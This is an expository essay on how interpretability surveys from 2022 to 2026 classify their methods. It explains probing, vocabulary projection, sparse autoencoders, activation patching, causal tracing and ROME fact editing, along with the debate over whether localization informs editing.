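# How interpretability surveys sort their methods, and which techniques became standard (2022–2026)

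## The techniques and the older ways of sorting them

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network and why it produces the outputs it does. Engineers choose a training procedure, which adjusts the network's weights, often billions of them, until it performs its task well. They don't choose what the network learns, and they don't know afterwards what any particular weight is for. Researchers have proposed many methods for studying what networks learn. Since 2022, a series of surveys and primers has tried to organize these methods, mostly as they apply to transformers, the kind of network that underlies nearly all current language models.

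A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads working in parallel first copy information from some token positions to others. A feed-forward layer, which many papers call an MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how every head and feed-forward layer adds its result to the residual stream, a running sum that starts with the original token vectors. After the last layer, the transformer converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores give its prediction of the next token.

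The running sum is convenient for interpretability because researchers can split it into the separate contributions of heads and layers. It is also crowded, because a feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons (the individual numbers it computes internally) as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one. Their results came from models with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers, and they called the lack of feed-forward layers a major weakness.

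### Features, circuits and superposition

Reading a network neuron by neuron is easiest if each neuron stands for one recognisable thing. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) found such neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, including a family that responds to curves at different orientations. It also described a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons like this, which the paper calls polysemantic, make it very hard to read a network one neuron at a time. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single connection between them amounts to 25 connections that can't be considered separately.

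Researchers therefore mostly describe networks in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in activation space, or a particular weighted combination of neurons. Activations are the numbers a network computes at an internal point while processing an input. A circuit is a subset of the network's components or features, with the connections between them, that carries out a particular task. For example, the curve detectors in InceptionV1 are part of a circuit. They take their input from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer, and the positive weights between the two layers' detectors trace the shape of a curve.

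Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a feature. The glossary of Olah and colleagues allows any scalar function of the input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered that definition and two others, and worked with the idea that a feature is a property for which a sufficiently large network would reliably have a dedicated neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, use a stricter definition, under which a feature's activation must both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. On that definition, a direction found only by reading activations remains a candidate feature until an experimenter changes it and sees the behaviour change.

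Superposition is the best-known explanation of polysemantic neurons. It is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. This is possible because a space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another but exponentially many that are nearly so. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others look faintly active too. Interference does little harm if features are rarely active together. In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

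That is a clean demonstration in a very small network, and according to its write-up, it is very unclear what generalises to real networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were no more features than neurons.

### The techniques

Most methods in the surveys are variations on a few techniques. A model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" can serve as an example.

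*Probing* tests whether a layer's activations carry a given piece of information. For example, a researcher might run many sentences about landmarks through the model, label each with the landmark's country, and train a small classifier, often a logistic regression, to predict the label from the activations alone. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) write that probing studies lacked consistent baselines and rarely checked their claims causally.

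*Vocabulary projection* treats an intermediate activation as a prediction over words. The researcher skips the remaining layers and converts the residual stream at a middle layer directly into token scores, using the model's own final conversion step. If "Paris" already has the highest score two thirds of the way through the model, the later layers may contribute little to that prediction. The best-known version is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist published in 2020. A later variant, the tuned lens, learns a separate correction for each layer.

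*Dictionary learning* rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labels in advance. It produces the directions, or features, sometimes millions of them, and a person or another language model then works out what each responds to. Barez and colleagues warn that many of these features may be non-causal or illusory.

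*Activation patching* changes the model's computation. The researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and a matching prompt about the Colosseum, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and measures how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". A large movement is evidence that the patched component carries information the answer depends on. Mueller and colleagues place this within causal mediation analysis, a framework from statistics, and treat an internal unit such as a neuron or attention head as a mediator between the input and the output.

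*Steering* adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. For example, Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests. Such a result shows that the direction has an effect but, as Barez and colleagues caution about this example, it does not rule out other representations of refusal elsewhere in the model.

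### What "attribution" can mean

People use the name of the remaining technique, attribution, for several procedures. In explainable AI, it means scoring how much each part of the input, such as the word "Eiffel" or "city", contributed to an output. In work on network internals, it means scoring the contribution of components such as heads or neurons. *Attribution patching* is a narrower term for estimating the effect of patching each component from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, so that the researcher doesn't have to run the model again for every component. In research on training data, attribution means tracing an output back to the examples that shaped the model.

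Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that separate communities developed these methods with much the same tools. They sort methods by what receives the score and by how the researcher computes it. A few entries give the idea:

| What receives the score | Alter it and compare | Use gradients | Fit a linear model |
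|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the input | Occlusion: cover a patch of the image | Saliency maps from plain gradients | LIME: imitate the model near one input |
| Training examples | Leave-one-out: remove an example and retrain | Influence functions: estimate that change without retraining | Datamodels: predict the output from the subset used in training |
| Internal components | Causal tracing and path patching, two forms of patching | Attribution patching | COAR: predict the output from the components left in place |

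Attribution patching gets its name from its position in the grid, because it studies components using gradients, as saliency maps do for inputs. Using gradients saves compute. Altering *d* inputs one at a time takes at least *d* runs of the model, while gradients need one pass or a few, and the same saving applies to heads and neurons.

The case that the rows share machinery seems strong, but that doesn't make them interchangeable, because knowing which word mattered doesn't tell us what the network did with it. Barez and colleagues give this reason for treating input attribution briefly. They also report doubts about its reliability, because different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and some are insensitive to the model's own parameters.

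### Sorting methods before 2022

Explainable AI, which is largely about justifying automated decisions to the people who rely on them, sorted its methods along two familiar axes. The first separates intrinsic methods from post hoc ones. A concept bottleneck model is intrinsic because its designers force every decision through a layer of human-specified concepts. LIME is post hoc because it approximates a finished model. The second axis separates local explanations, which cover a single prediction, from global ones, which cover the whole model. LIME is local, and DeepRED is global because it converts an entire network into a decision tree. These trees can be very large and take a lot of time and memory to build.

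Neither axis separates the techniques described above very well. Probing, projection, dictionary learning, patching and steering are all normally applied to an already trained network, so they all count as post hoc. Patching also doesn't fit neatly on the local/global axis, because it gives a local result for a single pair of prompts but something closer to a global one when averaged over thousands of pairs.

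Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, came closer to what later surveys needed by sorting explanations according to what they are about. Explanations of processing answer the question "Why does this particular input lead to that particular output?", and the paper compares them to a program's execution trace. Explanations of representation describe the information a network contains, which the paper compares to a program's data structures. These are subdivided into explanations of whole layers, single units and vectors, meaning other directions in the representation space. A third category, explanation-producing systems, covers networks designed to be easier to explain.

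Nearly all the later methods belong under representation, which in 2018 contained much less work than the scheme's other two categories. Gilpin and colleagues attribute this gap to the difficulty of evaluating work on representations. Under vectors they describe a single method, concept activation vectors, which finds the direction in a network's activations that matches a human concept. They class attention under explanation-producing systems, reasoning that attention weights reveal which information passes through the network. By 2019 researchers were disputing that use of attention. In later work on transformers, researchers mostly treat attention heads as something to explain.

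Language researchers had their own tradition, which Barez and colleagues say was most productive from 2016 to 2019, when many studies trained probes to test whether syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length could be recovered from a given layer. Belinkov and Glass surveyed the interpretability of neural language models in 2019, and Rogers and colleagues did the same in 2020 for BERT, an early transformer that many papers had studied. Probing work was organised by which linguistic property was present and in which layer. Researchers did not yet sort methods by whether they intervened on the model. According to Mueller and colleagues, experiments that changed activations first appeared around 2017–2018 and became popular in 2020, when Vig and colleagues proposed a way to score the causal importance of neurons and attention heads.

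*Zoom In* appeared the same year and offered no taxonomy of methods. It made three claims about networks: features are their fundamental units and correspond to directions, features connect through weights to form circuits, and similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks. Olah and colleagues called all three speculative and compared them with Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, one of which was badly wrong. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim, universality, chiefly that curve detectors and one other kind of low-level detector appeared in several image classifiers. If universality is mostly false, what researchers learn from one model may not hold for another, and they would have to focus on a few important models.

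In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that a neuron detects curves. They generate images that maximise the neuron's response, look at the photographs that excite it most, test it on synthetic curves, and rotate the inputs to see neighbouring detectors take over. Then they read the algorithm off the incoming weights, check which later neurons use the result, and rebuild the detector with weights set by hand. The later toolkit consists of different methods, including probing, activation patching, dictionary learning and steering. The part of *Zoom In* that lasted was its vocabulary for the things to look for. This vocabulary mattered because the field, as the essay described it, had no agreement on its objects, methods or standards of evaluation.

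### What a taxonomy does

Survey taxonomies can differ in their scope, the axes they use, where they place each method, and how much text they devote to it. These can vary independently, so they are worth checking separately.

Barez and colleagues are unusually explicit about what their survey covers. They require mechanistic analysis to engage with the model's internals and to support causal claims through intervention. They concede that training data attribution meets neither condition, but cover it in depth because researchers increasingly use it to check hypotheses from mechanistic work. They consider causal abstraction, which aligns a network's computation with a high-level causal diagram, arguably mechanistic, but discuss it only briefly because it needs its own theoretical framework. Both decisions are defensible, but neither follows from the two conditions they set.

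Surveys sort techniques along different axes, so the same technique can be classified differently from one survey to the next. In the 2018 scheme, probing would count as an explanation of representation, alongside concept activation vectors. Mueller and colleagues call it correlational, which ranks it lower in a survey of causal methods. It does not fit naturally into Zhang and colleagues' grid, because a probe does not divide up responsibility for an output. For Barez and colleagues, a plain probe is not mechanistic, but it can become so if a researcher uses the direction it found to intervene on the model.

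The space a survey gives a method is the easiest of the four to measure and probably the best indicator of the method's standing. The 2026 survey has about 22 pages on feature extraction, chiefly sparse autoencoders and their relatives, and roughly one page each on the logit lens and input attribution. A newcomer who reads it through will learn far more about sparse autoencoders than about saliency maps, whichever cells of the taxonomy they occupy.

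## The 2022 survey: sorting by part of the network

Four years earlier, *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gave methods much more equal space. It reviewed over 300 works and gave most kinds of method a paragraph or two. It was first posted in July 2022, then published at an IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, and last revised in August 2023. It has no heading for sparse autoencoders or activation patching, and one of its 21 headings is for circuits.

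### What the survey covers

Räuker and colleagues define an interpretability method as any process that describes an AI system's computations in terms people can understand. Their survey covers only "inner" methods, which explain a network's internal structures and representations rather than its data, its inputs and outputs, or the model as a whole. The 2024 survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* adopted the term and described mechanistic work as one approach to inner interpretability.

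The restriction leaves out black-box techniques, adversarial techniques (which look for inputs that make a model fail), input attribution, and neurosymbolic methods (which combine networks with explicit symbolic reasoning). Räuker and colleagues say these are no less valuable for building safer AI, and that many have major advantages. They chose inner methods partly because these suit certain goals, such as editing a network by hand, reverse engineering what it has learned, or detecting knowledge that a model has but doesn't show in its behaviour, and partly because there was already a great deal of interest in them.

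The boundary is not strict. The survey covers attribution when it scores neurons but not when it scores inputs. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs designed to fool it, has its own heading because it tends to make networks easier to interpret. In their discussion, Räuker and colleagues also count adversarial examples among possible interpretability tools.

### The axes

The main axis is the part of the network that a method explains: weights, individual neurons, subnetworks or latent representations (the activations of a whole layer taken together). Within each part, Räuker and colleagues keep the older division between intrinsic and post hoc methods. They also include a few headings for what they call hazards, which are properties of networks that make some interpretations unreliable. The last version has these headings, one of which belongs in two columns:

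| Part explained | Intrinsic | Post hoc | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Continual learning | Weight masking | Frivolous weights |
| Neurons | Continual learning | Dataset-based methods; feature synthesis; perturbation and ablation; gradient-based attribution | Polysemantic neurons; frivolous neurons |
| Subnetworks | Sparsity; modularity | Grouping neurons into modules; circuits | |
| Representations | Self-explaining models; adversarial training; disentanglement; tokens and attention | Tokens and attention; concept vectors; probing; representation comparison | |

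Räuker and colleagues sort methods first by the part of the network they target because, for an engineer with a goal, how a technique operates on a network typically matters more than whether it is used during or after training. This seems like a good reason to demote the older sorting by timing, but a weaker reason to sort by part, because methods aimed at different parts can operate in much the same way. For example, masking weights and ablating neurons both remove something to see what stops working. Methods aimed at the same part can also operate very differently. Some methods for studying neurons only record activations, while others change them.

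By the survey's own account, the scheme sometimes divides related methods. Continual learning appears under both weights and neurons, and methods for subnetworks are often variations or applications of methods for weights or neurons.

### Weights and neurons

Continual learning means training a network on new tasks without making it forget old ones. Some methods let certain weights change more for some tasks than for others, and some add new neurons when a new task arrives. Both leave the network with parts that specialise in known tasks, which gives those parts a natural interpretation. However, Räuker and colleagues note that researchers in this area had not been trying to improve interpretations. The survey's two headings on continual learning are therefore more a suggestion for future work than a report on existing interpretability research.

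Weight masking is a post hoc method that trains a mask to cover as many of a classifier's weights as possible while preserving its performance on a subset of the data. The remaining weights form a subnetwork specialised in that subtask. This is an automated search for a structure much like a circuit, although the survey classifies it under weights. A hazard of studying weights is that many of them hardly matter. Researchers can often prune a network to a very small fraction of its weights with little or no loss of performance, although the pruned network sometimes needs further training.

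The simplest dataset-based method for studying an individual neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most. Network dissection, a more elaborate method, compares the neuron's activations with a dataset labelled for many concepts, and later work produces a logical formula or a sentence describing what the neuron responds to. These methods can only find what is in the dataset. Feature synthesis avoids this limit by generating an input that maximises the neuron's response, as Olah and colleagues did for curve detectors. But Räuker and colleagues cite a study in which natural examples sometimes helped people predict a neuron's responses better than synthetic ones did.

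The survey covers perturbation and ablation in a single paragraph. If one neuron in an image classifier robustly and uniquely detects dogs, switching it off should make the classifier worse at recognising dogs. Räuker and colleagues note that the main advantage of such experiments is that they test counterfactuals, which helps to establish that a neuron affects behaviour. But they add that the effect of removing a neuron can depend on the context and on which other neurons the researcher removes. Shapley values, an idea from game theory, handle this by averaging a neuron's importance over many combinations of removals, though they are limited as causal explanations.

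The studies closest to activation patching are under a different heading, dataset-based methods. The survey cites them in a sentence on finding where transformers store specific information: Vig and colleagues' causal mediation study, two papers by Geiger and colleagues on causal structure in networks, and the work of Meng and colleagues on locating and editing facts in GPT. A survey of causal methods would group these papers with ablation, but this one puts ablation under another heading and places them alongside methods that match activations to labelled examples. Räuker and colleagues clearly understood the difference between correlational and causal evidence, but they didn't use it to sort methods.

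Gradient-based attribution applied to neurons is effectively a precursor of attribution patching. The survey warns that the method's estimates are only as good as the local linear approximation they rely on, and that it can't directly provide causal explanations.

Polysemantic and frivolous neurons both limit these methods. Interpretations of polysemantic neurons are more likely to be wrong or incomplete, and adversaries can exploit such neurons to attack a network. Räuker and colleagues treat the origin of polysemantic neurons as an open question, but mention the hypothesis that they help a network represent information more efficiently. Frivolous neurons are ones the network doesn't need. Engineers can prune some of them and remove others, which are redundant, by reworking the weight matrices. A researcher who ablates a frivolous neuron may see no effect, and so learn little about what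 it computes. Compressing the network first might help. In one study the survey cites, the neurons left after compression were more interpretable, and performance changed only marginally.

### Circuits and other subnetworks

On the survey's account, circuits analysis is largely an extension of work on neurons. It often starts by characterising neurons one at a time with the methods above. Researchers then work out how the neurons combine, usually from the size of the weights between them or from perturbation experiments. They take this second step because it can be hard to interpret a neuron correctly without knowing which others it influences.

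The single heading was probably deliberate. Räuker and colleagues thought that the AI safety community had paid disproportionate attention to circuits, partly because of articles in *Distill*, the online journal that published *Zoom In*. They still call mechanistic interpretability ambitious but potentially very valuable, and describe it as translating a network into something like pseudocode that a person can understand. They say the few attempts at it had moderate success, and suggest borrowing techniques from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs.

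The other headings under subnetworks, sparsity and modularity, cover ways to make networks easier to analyze. Sparsity means removing most of the connections, in some cases reducing the number of weights by almost two orders of magnitude with little or no loss in performance. One cited study combined sparsity with post hoc analysis of neurons to help a person edit a model, but another dissected pruned networks and found that their neurons were no more interpretable. Modularity means dividing the network into parts that researchers can study separately. A designer can build separate branches into the architecture or make modules compete for access to information. A researcher can also try to group the neurons of a trained network into modules.

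### Representations

The survey's category for latent representations includes probing and concept vectors, both familiar by 2022. Räuker and colleagues repeat the usual caution that a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe extracts. They add that a failed probe proves little either, because it may have too few parameters to extract information that is present.

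The survey describes concept vectors as a post hoc solution to the same type of problem that disentanglement addresses. Disentanglement aims to make features easier to identify in a layer's activations, ideally by getting each neuron to respond to one concept. Supervised versions train particular neurons to match concepts chosen in advance. Unsupervised versions include dropout (which randomly switches off neurons during training), neurons that compete for activation, and autoencoders trained so that their neurons activate more independently.

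The autoencoder papers cited under disentanglement are mainly about variational autoencoders, which learn a compressed description of data such as images, rather than sparse autoencoders. Later sparse autoencoders would have been awkward to place in this taxonomy because they are unsupervised, like the autoencoders under disentanglement, but are applied to a model that has already been trained, like concept vectors. The closest precedent in the survey may be a study under concept vectors that reversed the usual order by identifying directions first and then looking for explanations of them.

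Under the disentanglement heading, Räuker and colleagues also cite a result that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without built-in assumptions about both the models and the data. This warning still applies to dictionary learning, which became popular later. Sparse autoencoders, for example, assume that only a few features are active at once, and their results depend partly on how well that assumption holds.

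Räuker and colleagues classify work on tokens and attention as partly intrinsic and partly post hoc. This work includes studies by Geva and colleagues of how feed-forward layers promote concepts in vocabulary space, which are close to vocabulary projection, and maps of which tokens attend to which. Räuker and colleagues consider it hazardous to rely too heavily on attention maps, because the maps may not be faithful explanations and a transformer may have many heads it doesn't need.

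Self-explaining models produce explanations of their own decisions. Some image classifiers compare an input with learned prototypes, so the explanation amounts to "this input resembles these other examples". People can also ask a large language model for its reasons, but according to the survey, it is very unclear how accurately the answers explain the model's decisions.

Adversarial training is more relevant to interpretability than its name suggests. In work the survey cites, adversarially trained networks gave better results with feature synthesis, and their representations transferred better to other tasks. The relationship seems to run both ways, since methods that make networks more interpretable can also make them more robust to attack. Räuker and colleagues made interpretability's links to adversarial robustness, modularity, continual learning, compression and the study of human vision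 a central theme, and they claim to be the first to survey a number of these links. Much of this would have been unfamiliar to a reader who knew interpretability only from *Zoom In* and its successors.

The survey kept its four-part structure through its revisions. An earlier version went straight from probing to the general discussion, but the last one also covers representation comparison, which measures how similarly different networks represent the same inputs and so bears on the universality claim in *Zoom In*. The revisions also added the papers by Geiger and colleagues and *Toy Models of Superposition*, which appeared two months after the first version. The survey cites *Toy Models of Superposition* only as a caveat about concept vectors, so superposition was still a side issue in this taxonomy in August 2023.

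### The case against the field's habits

The last version's abstract calls the status quo in interpretability research "largely unproductive". The main complaint is that researchers treat hypotheses as conclusions. Someone studying a neuron can look at the data that excites it, synthesise inputs, perturb it and compute gradients. Even if the results strongly suggest one role for the neuron, that explanation may be incomplete or unfaithful to what the neuron does. Räuker and colleagues cite several cases in which counterexamples to plausible explanations were easy to find, including an "interpretability illusion" in BERT. They propose that an interpretation should yield nontrivial, testable predictions, and that people should trust it only for the kind of data used in the test.

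Räuker and colleagues also object to cherry-picking. Papers often present a method's most successful applications, which helps readers grasp the idea but shows little about how the method usually performs. They compare this to grading a system only on the test examples it did best on. They argue that a paper on circuits should instead explain neurons or subtasks chosen at random, or chosen by someone trying to make the method fail. Researchers should report at least average performance, and worst-case performance where the stakes are high. They also want explanations to come with some estimate of how likely they are to be right, for example from repeated trials or comparison with a random baseline.

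Their third criticism is of the use of small networks and simple tasks, such as classifying handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. Capsule networks, in which groups of neurons each represent a specific feature, performed impressively on MNIST and are easier to interpret than ordinary image classifiers, but they had not been competitive on image datasets much harder than CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The criticism is fair for methods meant to diagnose and debug real systems, but less convincing for experiments that aim to show that something is possible, as the toy models of superposition did.

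Many of the best explanations had required human experimentation and creativity, which nobody can supply for every part of a large network. Räuker and colleagues suggest using other models in place of people, for example to label what a synthesised image shows.

Räuker and colleagues most wanted benchmarks, which they hoped would do for interpretability what the ImageNet dataset had done for image classification. Some researchers already compared methods by how easily people could use them to produce plausible descriptions of parts of a network. Räuker and colleagues considered this valuable but only a proxy for usefulness. They favoured a debugging task in which an adversary implants a flaw in a network and researchers test whether a method allows someone to rediscover it. For post hoc methods, the organisers can hand out a network that already has the flaw. Intrinsic methods act during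 training, so the organisers need to supply a training procedure that implants it.

A test like this has a known right answer, which a plausible story about a neuron lacks. It is also closer to the use Räuker and colleagues had in mind, finding failures that nobody had thought to look for. For example, no dataset contains every type of offensive sentence, but people usually recognise one when they see it, so a method that found new failures for them to inspect would be useful. However, an implanted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training, or at least different, so a good score would not guarantee success on real faults.

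The taxonomy shows which methods apply to a neuron and which to a whole layer, but it does not include test results. Engineers could not use the survey to find out which methods worked best, because no widely accepted benchmark existed.

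## Patching, circuit search and dictionary learning before the 2024 surveys

Activation patching and sparse autoencoders had no headings in the 2022 survey, but both became common soon afterwards. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a practical guide, cites 24 papers that used some variant of patching, of which six date from 2019 to 2021, three from 2022 and fifteen from 2023. The list is not exhaustive, but it suggests that the technique spread mostly in 2023. Variants of patching went by several names, including interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis.

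### How activation patching works

A patching experiment needs two prompts that differ in one respect and a number that measures the model's answer. The prompts could be "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". A common choice for the number is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a token before it turns the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference here is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". The researcher then runs the model three times:

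1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the researcher saves its activations. Suppose the logit difference is 3.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt. It now prefers "Rome", and the logit difference is -1.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its saved value from the clean run. This could be the output of one feed-forward layer at the last token of the landmark's name. The later layers compute as usual from there. Suppose the logit difference is now 2.

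The normalised score is the share of the gap between the first two runs that the patch closes:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 0.75

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. Repeating the third run for every layer and token position maps where the relevant information is. The scores needn't add up to 1, because the same information can pass through several components in turn.

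The map covers only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts above are in English and ask for a city, so components that handle the language or the type of answer will score about zero, even if the model needs them. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that researchers can use this to choose what to study. Swapping the English prompt for an Italian one shows where the model represents the language, and swapping "city" for "country" shows where it works out which attribute to recall. Ablation, an older technique that sets an activation to zero, doesn't offer this choice because it destroys everything the activation carried.

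To measure a patch's effect, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer. Components add their results to the residual stream, so their effects on logits roughly add up, whereas the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference can make a patch that merely damages the model look like a partial success. In the corrupted run the model strongly favors the wrong answer, "Rome", and the damage can lower that answer's logit. They suggest checking the two answers' logits separately.

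### Why the direction of the patch matters

In the example above, the researcher put a clean activation into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run and tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. It is easy to assume that the two are mirror images, but they can give quite different results. Suppose that a component C produces the answer and takes its input from A and B:

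| How C combines its inputs | Denoising: which patches restore the answer? | Noising: which patches break the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | C only | A, B and C |
| C needs either A or B | A, B and C | C only |

If C needs both inputs, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one, corrupting A alone has no effect because B is still clean. A researcher who patches components one at a time in one direction can therefore miss two thirds of this small circuit. A figure caption in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* seems to reverse the pairing by matching noising with the either/or case, but working through the table supports Heimersheim and Nanda's version.

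The either/or case is common enough to be a practical problem. In some models, when a researcher disables an attention head, another head that previously did little takes over its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this backup restored about 70% of the lost effect. The remaining 30% was usually still visible, but the first head looked much less important than it was.

In denoising, the activation patched into a late component reflects what earlier layers computed in the clean run. Even if patching it restores the answer, the earlier components may have done most of the computation.

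### Mediation analysis and causal tracing

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, explain the statistics behind this kind of scoring with a drug trial. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. Aspirin is then a mediator. In a language model, the mediator is a neuron or attention head. A researcher can run the same sentence through the model with and without a change, whereas nobody can observe how a patient would have done on the other drug.

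Their case study was gender bias. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect of the change is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. They then split this into direct and indirect effects for each mediator. For the direct effect, they changed the word but held the mediator at its original value. For the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" but set the mediator to its value for "man". This second experiment is activation patching, with the result reported on a different scale.

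They found that a few components produced much of the effect. On a dataset of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, changing the attention of 10 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as changing all 144. The first six heads that their search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Individual neurons mattered most in the word embeddings and the first layer. As a control, they tested a copy of the model with random weights. Its total effect on sentences about professions was 0.12, compared with 112 in the trained model, so the bias clearly came from training. The figure of 10 heads somewhat overstates how concentrated the effect was, because many of the other heads reduced it. The 10 only had to match the effect that remained after the heads had partly cancelled one another out.

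Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied the same approach to facts. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising that needs only one prompt. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Space Needle", which usually kept the model from identifying it. They then restored one internal state at a time and measured how much of the probability of the correct answer, "Seattle", this recovered.

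They did this for 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. The effect at this earlier site was a new finding, while some effect just before the prediction was expected, since the answer has to be there by then. Feed-forward layers seemed to produce most of the earlier effect. Their contribution at the last subject token peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

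Meng and colleagues tested this by restoring a state while freezing the feed-forward layers above it at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. Freezing attention did not produce this pattern. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

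To test the hypothesis, Meng and colleagues edited facts directly with a method called ROME. It treats one weight matrix in a feed-forward layer as a memory that returns a stored value when given a key. To make the model say the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME computes the key that stands for "Space Needle" and searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix *W* to *W′* so that *W′* × key = value, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. On 10,000 records from a standard benchmark, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so this result alone is weak evidence for the hypothesis. Meng and colleagues relied mainly on harder tests, in which ROME's edits carried over to other phrasings without affecting other subjects, while each rival method failed at one or the other.

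The original form of causal tracing did not last long. Meng and colleagues reported that their results held up under different noise settings, but Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study by Zhang and Nanda in which slightly weaker noise let the model recover the right answer anyway. By 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda recommended replacing the noise with a second, real prompt and dropping the name "causal tracing", since people used it for both the noise-based version and denoising in general.

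### Does tracing show where to edit?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the traces show where an edit should go, as ROME's success had suggested. They used the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and 652 facts that it already completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the normalised tracing effect at several layers. They then applied ROME at each of these layers and recorded how far the edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

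Hase and colleagues found that tracing was a poor guide to where a fact could be edited most easily. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at a layer and the success of an edit there was -0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero in most layers. In their regressions, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored well outside the layers that people normally edited, but edits at the usual layers still worked.

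ROME's results may have left little for causal tracing to predict. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance explained by the choice of layer was probably the gap between that layer and the others. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four variants of the task, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. These left more to predict, since the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average across all of them, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. That maximum came from an artificial task designed to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, in which the editor had to force the right answer from a noisy input.

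Hase and colleagues argued that their results did not make tracing useless, because tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing shows where a representation carries information during a run, while editing tests where a change to the weights will alter the output. A transformer adds to its residual stream layer by layer, so an edit in one layer may override what other layers contribute. They summarised this hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", which is close to Meng and colleagues' earlier conjecture about the middle layers. Tracing also correctly pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

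This reply seems right to me as a defence of tracing, but it is damaging to a common habit.

Many studies had changed one part of a model, seen its behaviour change, and taken this as evidence that the part stored the relevant information. If the same change would have worked in another part, the experiment adds little evidence about location. Hase and colleagues used short English prompts about simple facts and two fairly small models, so other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

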